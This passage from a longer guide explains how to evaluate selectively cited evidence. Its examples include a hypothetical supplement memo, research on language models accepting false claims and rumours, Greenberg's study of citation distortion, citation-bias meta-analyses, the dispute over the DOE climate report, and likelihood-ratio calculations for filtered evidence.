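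The samples may also be small. The paper describes 130 research questions, but some of the success rates it reports, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, can't come from 130 questions and could come from 30. All 14 models predate the current generation, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest.

The finished supplement memo would get full marks on all three questions, because its links would work, the linked pages would be about the supplement, and the trials would have found what the memo reports. But each score covers only one sentence and one page, so it doesn't show whether the trial was well run, whether the recommendation follows from it, or what the memo left out. AI-written summaries miss the same things. Haan's program also judges each source alone, and Baethge and Jergas say explicitly that their error rates don't cover selective citation.

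### Writing out the missing premise

To judge the inference, the reviewer has to write down the warrant, the argument's unstated premise. The memo's argument might look like this:

- *Evidence:* In four trials, people with a deficiency had fewer falls when they took the supplement.
- *Warrant:* People over 65 in general would benefit as people with a deficiency did.
- *Conclusion:* Everyone over 65 should take the supplement.

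The reviewer can ask whether any of the four sources states the warrant or gives evidence for it. If the trials enrolled only people with a deficiency, none of them can. The reviewer then deletes the warrant and checks what the evidence still supports. Here, the trials still give some reason to offer the supplement to people over 65 who have the deficiency. The ministry could act on that narrower recommendation, provided the six trials missing from the memo don't undermine it.

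To be fair, a reviewer should write the weakest warrant that would make the argument work, since almost any argument can be refuted by giving it an absurdly strong premise. The adviser doesn't need to assume that everyone benefits equally, only that most people over 65 would benefit enough to justify the cost. A warrant missing from the cited sources may still be true, or have good evidence elsewhere. Finding the gap gives the reviewer a specific question to ask the author.

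Sometimes the source is a person's judgement. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), treated arguments from expert opinion as reasonable but provisional, and proposed six critical questions for testing them. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Does the claim fall within their field?
3. What exactly did they say, and does it imply the claim?
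4. Are they honest and unbiased?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Does their opinion rest on evidence?

Suppose the memo also quotes a professor of geriatric medicine who says, "I recommend it to most of my patients." She is an expert in the field, but her patients may have come to her because they kept falling, so her recommendation doesn't imply that everyone over 65 should take the supplement. And if her opinion rests on the same four trials, quoting her adds little support but makes the memo look better supported, because the reader would be counting the same evidence twice.

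### Real papers behind false claims

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reconstruction to health misinformation that cites real research. The researchers took 184 false or inaccurate claims, each of which misrepresented a scientific publication, from articles by the fact-checking organisation Health Feedback. For each claim, they wrote down the true statement it started from, the details of the study that undermined the claim, and the false premises needed to reach it anyway.

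One of the claims was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study did find that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus, but it used cell cultures and the virus that causes SARS, not the one that causes COVID-19. To get from the study to the claim, a reader has to assume that results in cells carry over to people, that the two viruses respond alike, and that the two drugs work alike. These assumptions may seem harmless when they are passed over quickly, but each needs its own evidence, which the study doesn't supply.

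The arguments contained one to five such gaps, 2.4 on average. When three annotators worked on the same argument, each found an average of 72.5% of the gaps in the final version, so a single careful reviewer will probably miss some. The annotators also agreed only moderately on what to call each fallacy, but the label hardly matters once a reviewer has written down the unstated premise. For instance, a claim about vaccines relied on a study of the spike protein on the virus itself. This could be called an ambiguity, because the claim used one name for two proteins, or a false equivalence, because it assumed that they behave alike.

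Writing the missing premise also seems to be the hard part for language models. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 a claim, the true statement behind it and the detail that undermined it. GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was correct for about 32% of the gaps in reasoning. When they also gave it the missing premise, written by an annotator, it named the fallacy correctly up to 77% of the time.

That experiment used short paraphrases of the studies, taken from fact-checks that had already explained what was wrong. Someone reading the original paper has no such help. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), by the same group, therefore used passages from the original papers, and the results were worse. The researchers asked four language models whether false claims were true, first from memory and then with the relevant passages provided.

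| Model | Called false claims true, from memory | Called false claims true, with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 44.4% |

Accurate evidence from real papers made every model more likely to accept a false claim. The low acceptance rates from memory may be partly due to training data, which may have included public fact-checks of these claims. Even so, the passages were enough to override what the models had apparently learned. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

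Checking a source is difficult partly because the passage that undermines a claim often doesn't resemble the claim. A program searching for text about chloroquine and coronavirus will easily find the result, but to flag the words "Vero E6 cells" as a problem, it also has to take into account that the claim is about people. Human readers can miss such details too if they search a paper for the sentence behind a footnote and stop once they find it, since the methods section is often the better place to look.

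Asking a model which fallacy an argument commits doesn't help much. In preliminary tests, Glockner and colleagues found that models reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of true ones. Models will usually report a fault when the question assumes there is one. A reviewer should ask what the argument needs and whether any cited source provides it, because a good argument can pass that test. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), which builds on this work, sets out a similar standard for judging a model's explanation when it differs from an expert's. The explanation should be faithful to the cited study, relevant to the claim, and sufficient for the verdict.

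### When the model supplies the missing step

The police officer in Hu and colleagues' example is a good case for practice. He was present at the start of the attack and later died. To conclude from this that he was the first victim, a reader needs a premise such as "someone who was there at the start and died must have died before anyone else". No report states this, and it isn't true in general. Without it, the reports support only the claim that he was there at the start and died.

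Hu and colleagues gave this case to language models as one of 1,090 rumours from six news events that people had discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, a model received a set of posts whose individual statements were accurate but did not establish the rumour. It first gave its own conclusions, before being told which rumour was being tested, and then judged whether the posts supported that rumour. In all five runs described for this case, a model accepted that the officer was the first victim, after giving its initial conclusions a confidence of 0.92 out of 1. In another example, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and a model treated 13 as the number of hostages.

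Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers asked two of the models for step-by-step reasoning, which raised acceptance by three points in one and seven in the other, perhaps because the models used the extra steps to elaborate a story they were already likely to accept.

A second opinion helped little. When the researchers took a majority vote of five runs, acceptance was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Another model, acting as judge with access to the original posts and all five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. Five readers who make the same assumption about the same posts don't provide five independent pieces of evidence, and the same caution applies to a committee whose members have all read one memo.

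None of the models dates from 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so accepting one was not always a factual mistake. But the researchers had asked what the posts established, and accepting a rumour was still a mistake about that.

In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the post that, read alone, most increased a model's belief in the rumour. This reversed the model's verdict in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. The experiment shows which posts influenced the verdict, but not whether that influence was justified. Individual posts had similarly uneven effects in artificial examples where the posts did establish the conclusion. A reviewer who can identify the sentence that convinced them knows where to look, but still has to check whether it should have convinced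 them.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

Hu and colleagues built a program, the Grounded Monitor, to automate part of this check. A language model reads each post and assigns it one of four labels. A post *grounds* the claim if its being accurate would be enough to make the claim true. The other three labels are for posts that only suggest the claim, count against it, or are unrelated to it. The monitor then sets the suggestive posts aside and checks whether any grounding post remains. This resembles deleting the warrant to see what is left, except that the monitor considers posts one at a time.

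The monitor also scores how strongly the posts as a whole promote the claim. It adds the number of grounding and suggestive posts, subtracts the number that count against the claim, and divides the result by half the total number of posts, rounded up. The score is limited to the range 0 to 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim. For example, if two of seven posts are suggestive and none are grounding or opposing, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, which is just enough to raise an alarm.

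The monitor raised an alarm for 91.1% of 158 misleading sets of posts, and for only 4.4% of 158 ordinary sets drawn from the same events. However, the ordinary posts were a random selection in time order and mostly had little to do with the rumour. The ordinary sets had an average promotion score of 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the misleading sets. The monitor could therefore do well in this comparison just by detecting that many posts pointed towards the same claim.

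The researchers also ran a harder comparison, with 80 true claims presented in the same way as the rumours. Given a random rumour and a random true claim, the promotion score ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.502, which is no better than chance. The number of grounding posts did somewhat better, at 0.664. The monitor found at least one grounding post for 38.8% of the true claims and 6.3% of the rumours. It found none for the other 61.2% of the true claims, and since these sets also promoted their claims strongly, most of them would presumably have set off the alarm. The false alarm rate would then be near 60%, compared with 4.4% before.

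Hu and colleagues then showed the alarm to four models as a warning and let them answer "uncertain". The models' accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the posts used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in a version with fictional names. However, "uncertain" counted as a correct answer for a rumour, and 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66.4%. With the warning, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% in the version with fictional names, and lower with real ones. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept claims, especially since the warning included an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the claim had only suggestive support.

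The monitor misses support for many true claims because it doesn't combine posts. Hu and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's rapid descent. One post reports its altitude at a certain time and another reports a much lower altitude soon afterwards. Together the posts may establish the descent, but the monitor would label each as merely suggestive because neither establishes it alone. The monitor found grounding posts for 40.3% of the true claims that stated a single fact and 25.0% of those that required an interpretation.

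This limits the monitor's use on policy arguments, where good conclusions often depend on several sources. It would probably flag a careful review of all ten supplement trials, because no single trial settles what everyone over 65 should do. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to identify the premises a conclusion needs, tie each to its source and check the steps between them. For the aeroplane, it would check that both readings came from the same aircraft and were close enough in time to imply a rapid descent. For the supplement, it would check whether the ten trials enrolled comparable people, gave similar doses and counted falls in the same way.

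## Finding the evidence that was left out

To find the six trials missing from the supplement memo, someone has to search beyond it. The search needs some care, because the easiest methods tend to lead back to studies that people already cite.

### Searching without relying on the author's footnotes

For a claim about what works or what causes what, a reviewer can go through these steps in order:

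1. Restate the claim as a neutral question. For the memo, this might be "How does this supplement affect the number of falls among people over 65?"
2. Search for the claim's denial, using phrases such as "no effect on falls" or "no difference in falls".
3. Look for a systematic review, in which researchers try to find every study on a question and report how they chose among them.
4. For each source the author cites, look up the later papers that cite it.
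5. List every comparable study with its design, size and result.
6. Mark the ones the author cited.

A systematic review can save most of the work of finding omitted evidence. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Bishop (2019) describes reading in a paper's introduction that MRI studies find part of the cerebellum, a brain region, to be smaller in autistic children. Surprised, she did a quick search and found a review of 16 MRI studies. Five had found a larger cerebellum in autism, and only one had found a smaller one. The single study the paper cited for the MRI claim had found that part to be small only relative to the rest of the cerebellum, which was larger than usual.

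Looking up later papers that cite the first report of a result helps because researchers who fail to repeat the result will usually cite that report, even if nobody cites theirs. Working backwards through reference lists is riskier because they contain only studies that somebody chose to cite, so the search misses neglected ones. Vassar, Johnson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews* that this can bring citation bias into a review. Citation bias is a measured tendency across a literature to cite favourable findings more often than unfavourable ones of comparable quality.

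Database searches can also miss evidence. They usually cover only titles, abstracts and keywords, and Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) point out in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* that abstracts focus on positive findings. If a trial of the supplement measured bone density, strength and falls, and only bone density improved, its abstract may not mention falls. Searching for the supplement by itself and reading the full papers can uncover such results. Trial registers, where researchers record trials before running them, can also reveal studies that were never published. Bishop describes a set of registered antidepressant trials in which nearly all the positive trials were published, but only about half of those with null results were.

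Once the list is complete, the reviewer can look for a rule that would include the studies the author cited and exclude the rest, such as a minimum sample size, a certain dose or a cut-off date. If a sensible rule fits, the author may have a good defence. If the cited studies differ from the rest only in supporting the author's argument, the author has selected them for their results, knowingly or not.

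A pattern that looks like selection by result can have an innocent cause. *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche's history of the subject, mentions reviews of pneumococcal vaccines that were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. Reviewers with no prejudice against the vaccines would have produced a similar pattern if they preferred recent trials, because all seven trials in adults from before 1980 had supported the vaccines and six of the seven later ones had not.

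The list for the memo has ten trials. The four that the adviser cited found fewer falls, and the other six found no difference. Someone choosing four of the ten at random would pick exactly those four once in 210 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. The four trials enrolled people with a deficiency, which may be why the adviser chose them. If none of the other six did, the adviser could defend citing only these four, but would then have to limit the recommendation to people with the deficiency. If some of the six did, that reason fails and the adviser needs a better one. How much to lower confidence in the recommendation is a separate calculation.

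### How one claim about a muscle disease gained authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) searched an entire literature for evidence that had been left out. He studied the claim that beta-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. At least 200 articles had presented this claim as likely or established, and researchers were using it to guide research and treatment trials.

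Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that addressed the claim and 675 citations among them. He recorded which papers contained experimental data on patients' muscles and whether each citation supported the claim, criticised it or was neutral.

Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, contained data supporting the claim. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and Greenberg also faults the four for not saying how many muscle fibres were affected. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

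These data papers received 214 citations. The four supportive papers got 94% of them, about 50 each, and the six critical papers got 6%, about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so the bias seems to have been against the findings and not the people. That laboratory's researchers never again cited one of these two papers, though they cited other data papers on beta-amyloid 104 times.

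Greenberg calls the next distortion amplification, the spread of a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Review articles and papers on animal or cell experiments cited the supportive data, and later authors cited those reviews and papers. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites four data papers, a new article that cites only the review adds one citation but five paths, one to the review and four through it to the data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Of all the paths, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

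The path counts show how a handful of reviews could determine what later authors knew about. Someone who relied on those reviews would have had little chance of hearing about the critical data. The counts don't measure how convincing people found the claim, because paths multiply whenever people cite papers that cite other papers, as they would for a true claim.

Some authors cited a critical paper but changed its meaning, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. One paper had reported neither beta-amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing beta-amyloid in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Readers could have noticed this problem by opening the cited paper, but they would have had to search for the papers that were left out.

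Papers also cited hypotheses as facts, which Greenberg calls citation transmutation. One of the laboratory's papers had suggested that beta-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given for some version of this idea, nine were dead-end citations, leading to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

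The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg obtained nine successful proposals to the US National Institutes of Health through a freedom-of-information request, and eight of them contained citation bias or some form of invented support. Of their 23 citations to the experimental data, one was to a critical finding.

To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature without it. Wherever a paper contained a supportive statement, he added a reference to equivalent critical findings available at the time. He then recalculated which papers counted as authorities, using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Five of the six critical papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones.

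That result follows partly from the method, because Greenberg had added citations and the method calculates authority from them. It still shows that bias against critical findings was enough to explain why they were obscure. It can't show what researchers would have believed after reading those findings, or whether the claim is true, which Greenberg did not test. He did most of the classification himself, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

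Greenberg gives a fairly mundane reason for part of the pattern. Researchers who find something have more to write about it and cite their earlier work each time, while those who find nothing usually move on.

### How common the pattern is

Greenberg's case is extreme. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 52 studies of citation bias. Papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Papers whose authors concluded that their results supported their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as papers whose authors did not (2.0 to 3.7). The corresponding ratio in Greenberg's network was more than 20. The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

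Duyx and colleagues set out to gather all the available evidence, but Gøtzsche noticed that they had missed his own 1987 study of the subject. Its title included "reference bias", which matched one of their search terms, and three of the studies they included had cited it. The omission did not help their argument, because Gøtzsche had also found bias. A careful team can easily miss a relevant paper, so one missing study is weak evidence against an author.

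Researchers disagree about what these ratios mean. One large study in the meta-analysis found that significant results doubled a paper's citations, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the journal's prestige. Authors may simply cite prominent journals more often. Gøtzsche objects that significant results help a paper get into a prominent journal, so the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Under either explanation, someone judging the memo will come across favourable studies more easily.

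Researchers can separate some of the possible causes by listing every citation that authors could have made. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, did this for 169 papers on a chemical used in plastics. They counted 12,432 possible citations from one paper to another, of which authors had made 808. After adjustment for study design, the odds of citation were about 1.5 times as high for papers with significant results as for those without. The odds were about five times as high when the two papers shared an author. Sixty of the papers received no citations from the others.

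The same group found a less worrying pattern in a smaller literature. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) studied 36 articles on whether swimming in chlorinated pools contributes to childhood asthma. Authors clearly favoured some articles over others, but many of their preferences were defensible. For example, they made 51% of the possible citations to the largest studies and 20% of those to the smallest. Articles that supported the link with asthma had 1.8 times the odds of being cited, but this result was not robust.

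Later work has not settled how widespread citation bias is. In *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021), the same team compared six biomedical topics and found evidence of it in four. *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* found no overall citation bias in its field. It detected bias in eight of 126 meta-analyses, but chance alone would produce about six.

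*Citation Biases and Citation-Boosting Strategies*, the latest overview, by Lund, Lie and colleagues, covers 165 studies in the health sciences. Of the 786 analyses in those studies, 55% linked some feature of a paper to more citations. But the overview counts 54 features, many of them unrelated to a paper's results, so this figure doesn't measure citation bias. Lund and colleagues also suspect that studies finding such links are more likely to be published, which would make the research on citation bias itself one-sided.

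These averages give a reviewer reason to search, especially on medical questions, but the reviewer needs the list of comparable studies to show that a particular author chose unfairly.

### Forgetting a study you know well

Bishop, who studies children's language problems, gives an example from her own work. She used to cite three twin studies in her talks, all of which had found a strong genetic influence. In 2005, colleagues published a twin study with very different results. Bishop had collaborated with them and knew the findings well, yet for a year or two she didn't mention the study. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature to write a review.

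She had formed a clear view and found it harder to remember results that didn't fit, but she hadn't decided to hide anything. When she had to account for the conflict, she looked more closely at the 2005 study and found a plausible explanation. She points out that she had never examined the three studies that agreed with her as closely. She also admits that she would almost certainly not have cited Greenberg's paper if it had found no bias.

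Before suspecting dishonesty, an editor who finds the six missing trials should therefore ask the adviser, "Did you consider these, and why did you leave them out?" An honest adviser can answer that, and may have a good reason that the editor missed.

### When the missing studies might be worse

An author may reply that the uncited studies were poor. This is often a reasonable defence, since a badly run trial deserves less weight than a good one. The reviewer can easily test it by choosing a few criteria, such as size, random assignment and how many participants dropped out, and applying them to every study on the list, cited or not. It helps to choose the criteria before looking at the results, because reviewers may be tempted to find faults only in the studies they dislike.

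Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues (2014), in *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story*, made such a comparison for research on whether stressful work causes heart disease. They used seven studies that each followed a group of workers over time, along with quality scores from 0 to 12 that other researchers had already assigned. A relative risk of 2 means that people with stressful jobs had twice the risk of heart disease of those without, and 1 means no difference.

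| Citations | Year published | Relative risk | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 2002 | 2.20 | 4 |
| 255 | 1989 | 1.94 | 6 |
| 219 | 2003 | 1.57 | Not scored |
| 200 | 1992 | 0.94 | 8 |
| 125 | 1989 | 0.94 | 6 |
| 120 | 1994 | 1.48 | 8 |
| 79 | 2002 | 0.80 | 8 |

The most-cited study, by Kivimäki himself, reported the highest risk and had the lowest quality score. The least-cited study found no increase in risk and shared the top score. Quality doesn't explain the citations here, but seven studies are too few to support a general rule, and the most-cited one also appeared in by far the most prominent journal.

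The claim held up reasonably well. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found a relative risk of 1.34, so stressful work was associated with more heart disease, but the association was much weaker than the favourite paper suggested. Selective citation can exaggerate a real effect as well as make a nonexistent one seem real.

Evidence from other topics mostly points the same way. Gøtzsche's 1987 study compared the earlier trials cited in each report of an arthritis drug trial with all those the report's authors could have known about. The selection favoured the new drug in 44 reports, went against it in 22 and was neutral in ten. The methodological quality of the cited trials did not explain the imbalance. He also describes the literature on clearing dust mites from the homes of people with asthma, where the most-cited trial had only seven patients per group and wrongly claimed a benefit. The swimming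 research is a counterexample, because authors there preferred larger studies.

If the adviser says that the six missing trials were too small, the reviewer should check the size of the four in the memo. If the same size cutoff would also exclude two of those four, size can't be the reason for the selection.

### The US Department of Energy's climate report

Public disputes are harder to judge than a list of ten trials, because the two sides often disagree about which studies are comparable. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy (2025) released a report by five researchers, which it described as an evaluation of existing peer-reviewed literature and government data. According to the summary on the department's *Climate* page, they concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed. At the time, the government was preparing to revoke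 the "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions depend on that finding.

Five weeks later, more than 85 scientists published a review of over 400 pages, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025). In its summary, Dessler and Kopp say the DOE report has "pervasive problems with misrepresentation and selective citation". For example, the report states that US tide gauges in aggregate show no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise. According to Dessler and Kopp, it offers no statistical analysis for this and does not discuss the extensive research that has found acceleration. They also object that the report uses the US Corn Belt, less than 1% of the planet's area, to argue that climate models exaggerate warming. Across the Northern Hemisphere, they say, the models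 are as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it.

One of the five, the climatologist Judith Curry, replied on her blog in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (Curry, 2025). She praises the critics for responding in detail and accepts some of their points, including one about tornadoes, but says she would not change any of the report's conclusions. On sea level, she cites a new paper that found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95% of the locations it tested. On the Corn Belt, she writes, "Well yes, this is an economically important region where the models perform poorly."

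Her reply about sea level doesn't answer the objection. The disputed statement was about US gauges as a group, but the new paper tested each location separately. Sea level at a single gauge varies so much from year to year that a real acceleration can easily fail a significance test there, yet be clear when many gauges are combined. Dessler and Kopp say the combined gauges for the contiguous United States show acceleration.

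Her defence of the Corn Belt example uses two criteria for choosing a region. Economic importance is a reasonable one, particularly in a discussion of farming. But a region chosen because the models perform poorly there can't show how well they perform in general.

The critics' review deserves the same scrutiny. Dessler and Kopp acknowledge that the review, which had to be written in only 30 days, must contain errors too. Curry quotes the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr., who found stronger and weaker claims in both documents and complained that the critics had ignored some of his research that the Department's report had cited accurately.

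Later events did little to settle the scientific argument. Environmental groups sued, and the Department disbanded the group that wrote the report, as Bradley (2025), a supporter of the report, noted that September. The Environmental Protection Agency revoked the endangerment finding in February 2026. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a court motion from that July by states, cities and environmental groups opposed to the decision. They state that a federal court found the group had violated transparency laws, and that the agency's final rule disclaimed reliance on the report. The transparency ruling concerned how the group worked, and the agency may have dropped the report for legal reasons, so readers still have to check the citations to know whether they were fair.

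One disputed citation concerns "greening", the increase in plant growth that satellites have observed around the world. The Department's report cites two papers, Piao and colleagues (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2024), for the statement that greening continues with "no evidence of slowdown". In *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon, Hickman and colleagues asked scientists to comment on the report. Delphine Deryng, who has been a lead author for the UN's climate panel, replied that the paper by Chen and colleagues does not support the statement. According to its abstract, which she quotes, drought did not necessarily turn greening into browning but "slowed down the rate of greening".

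The quoted sentence could mean that greening slowed overall, which would contradict the Department's authors, or that drought kept greening below the rate it would otherwise have reached, which is compatible with a steady or even rising global rate. Deciding between these readings would require the paper's estimates of the global rate over time. The Department's authors left out a relevant qualification about drought, so it seems fair to call their statement incomplete, but the quoted sentence isn't enough to justify Carbon Brief's label of "false".

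A second citation from the same part of the report has a clearer problem. A section on how carbon dioxide contributes to greening cites Piao and colleagues' observation of greening even in the Arctic. An anonymous scientist told Carbon Brief that the paper identifies warming, not the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide, as the main cause there. If so, the citation is accurate but gives little support to the section's argument.

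Another anonymous commenter pointed out that the section omitted a study that found greening had reversed around 2000 across 90% of the world's vegetated area. Curry responded to criticism of the section by saying that none of its statements are incorrect, though "maybe" it should have more references. A reviewer following the search procedure would list that study beside the two the authors cited, and compare their data and methods before deciding which to trust.

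## How much to believe an argument built from selected evidence

An editor who knows or suspects that the supplement memo leaves out trials still has to decide how much to believe its recommendation. The four trials are filtered evidence, meaning evidence the reader sees only because someone chose to show it. The editor will be too confident if they ignore that selection, but discarding the memo would lose whatever the trials do show. With a few assumptions and some short arithmetic, the editor can reach a more sensible level of confidence.

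### Updating on the choice as well as the content

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but may leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is real evidence because boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones. But if boxes have enough different features, a clever arguer can find a few encouraging ones on almost any box. Yudkowsky's basic rule is that the listener should update both on the stamp and on the fact that the arguer chose to mention it.

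He also gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, landing heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, the probability that the coin is biased towards heads is 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the same report means that the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is only 6%.

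It therefore helps to ask what the author would have written if the evidence had been different. A related essay, *The Bottom Line*, compares the clever arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes and then writes down a probability. Different boxes would have led the inquirer to a different number, while the arguer's conclusion depends only on which box's owner paid more. Similarly, if the adviser would have recommended the supplement whatever the trials found, the recommendation adds no evidence beyond the trials.

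### The supplement memo in numbers

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update, a reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose the reader starts at even odds that the supplement works, and each of the ten trials independently favours it with probability 0.7 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. A trial that found no difference counts as unfavourable. These are fairly weak tests, since a useless supplement would still be favoured in four trials out of ten on average.

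A reader who takes the memo at face value gives each favourable trial a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Four such trials together give 1.75⁴, about 9.4, so the odds become 9.4 to 1.

A more careful reader knows that researchers have run ten trials and assumes that the adviser would show four favourable ones whenever at least four existed. This reader learns only that at least four of the ten were favourable. The probability of that is 0.989 if the supplement works and 0.618 if it doesn't, a ratio of just 1.6.

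A reader who finds the other six trials can use the whole record. Each unfavourable trial has a ratio of 0.3/0.6, or one half, so together the six divide the 9.4 by 64, which gives about 0.15.

| What the reader takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| Four favourable trials, at face value | 9.4 | 90% |
| At least four favourable trials out of ten | 1.6 | 62% |
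| Four favourable and six unfavourable trials | 0.15 | 13% |

The reader at 62% has reasoned correctly from what they know. The full record could have contained anything from four to ten favourable trials, and it happened to contain four. This reader also had to guess how the adviser chose the trials, which a reader with the whole record doesn't need to do, because the adviser's motives make no difference once all ten results are known. That is a good reason to search for missing trials before speculating about why they are missing.

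When a search isn't possible, small differences in the adviser's habits can matter a lot. Suppose the adviser would have cited every favourable trial. A reader who knows that ten trials exist can then infer that the other six were unfavourable, and should put the probability at 13%. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a listener whose belief rises with each point the clever arguer makes, then drops sharply when he stops, because he evidently has no more. In this example, the probability climbs from 50% to 62% over the four trials and falls to 13% when the list ends. But if the adviser had room for only four trials, the reader learns nothing from the list ending there.

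### Changing the assumptions

If an adviser shows four favourable trials whenever four exist, their value as evidence depends heavily on how many trials there are in total, which most readers of a memo don't know.

| Trials that exist | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 90% |
| 6 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.02 | 50% |

With 20 trials, an adviser could almost always find four favourable ones, even for a useless supplement, so seeing them means next to nothing.

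Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 4, 10 or 20 trials exist. The reader should average the probabilities of seeing such a memo across the three cases, first assuming that the supplement works and then assuming that it doesn't, and divide the first average by the second. The result is about 1.4, or 58%. Averaging the three ratios instead would wrongly give 4.0. The correct result is so low because four favourable trials are much easier to produce from a large collection, so seeing the memo cuts the chance that only four trials exist from one in three to about 7%.

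The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If all four favourable trials came from one laboratory, they may share patients, methods or mistakes, as two of the influential papers in Greenberg's study of a muscle disease probably shared data. In the extreme case, the four would always agree and so count as one trial, with a ratio, even at face value, of 1.75, or 64%. If there were only a 50% chance of this, the ratio would still fall from 9.4 to 2.2. Shared origins can also weaken the case against the supplement. If the six unfavourable trials all came from one laboratory and counted as one, the ratio for the whole record would be 4.7, and the supplement would probably work after all.

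An honest author can regain much of the lost confidence by stating a rule for including trials. Suppose the adviser writes that the memo covers every trial with at least 500 participants, and exactly four qualify. If the adviser set the threshold without regard to the results, the reader can take the four trials at their face value of 9.4. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), which presents an economic model of advocates who choose what evidence to show, similarly proves that taking the displayed evidence at face value is exactly right for a reader who believes it was selected independently of both the truth and the results.

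The adviser has to choose the rule before seeing the results. If the adviser looked at the results first and then found a threshold that only favourable trials met, the four trials provide about as much evidence as they would without a rule. A reader can be more confident if the ministry uses the same threshold in every memo, or if the adviser published it before searching.

Trials excluded by a fair rule are still evidence. A reader who finds six small, unfavourable trials should count them, but give them less weight than larger ones. If small trials favour the supplement with probability 0.6 when it works and 0.5 when it doesn't, six unfavourable ones reduce the ratio from 9.4 to about 2.5, which still leaves a 71% probability that the supplement works.

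None of these inputs is precise, and the result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who first gave the supplement a 20% chance would end at 70%, 29% or 4% instead of 90%, 62% or 13%. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption the conclusion depends on. For this memo, that assumption is usually the number of trials that exist, which a search can help establish.

### Why readers shouldn't dismiss selected evidence

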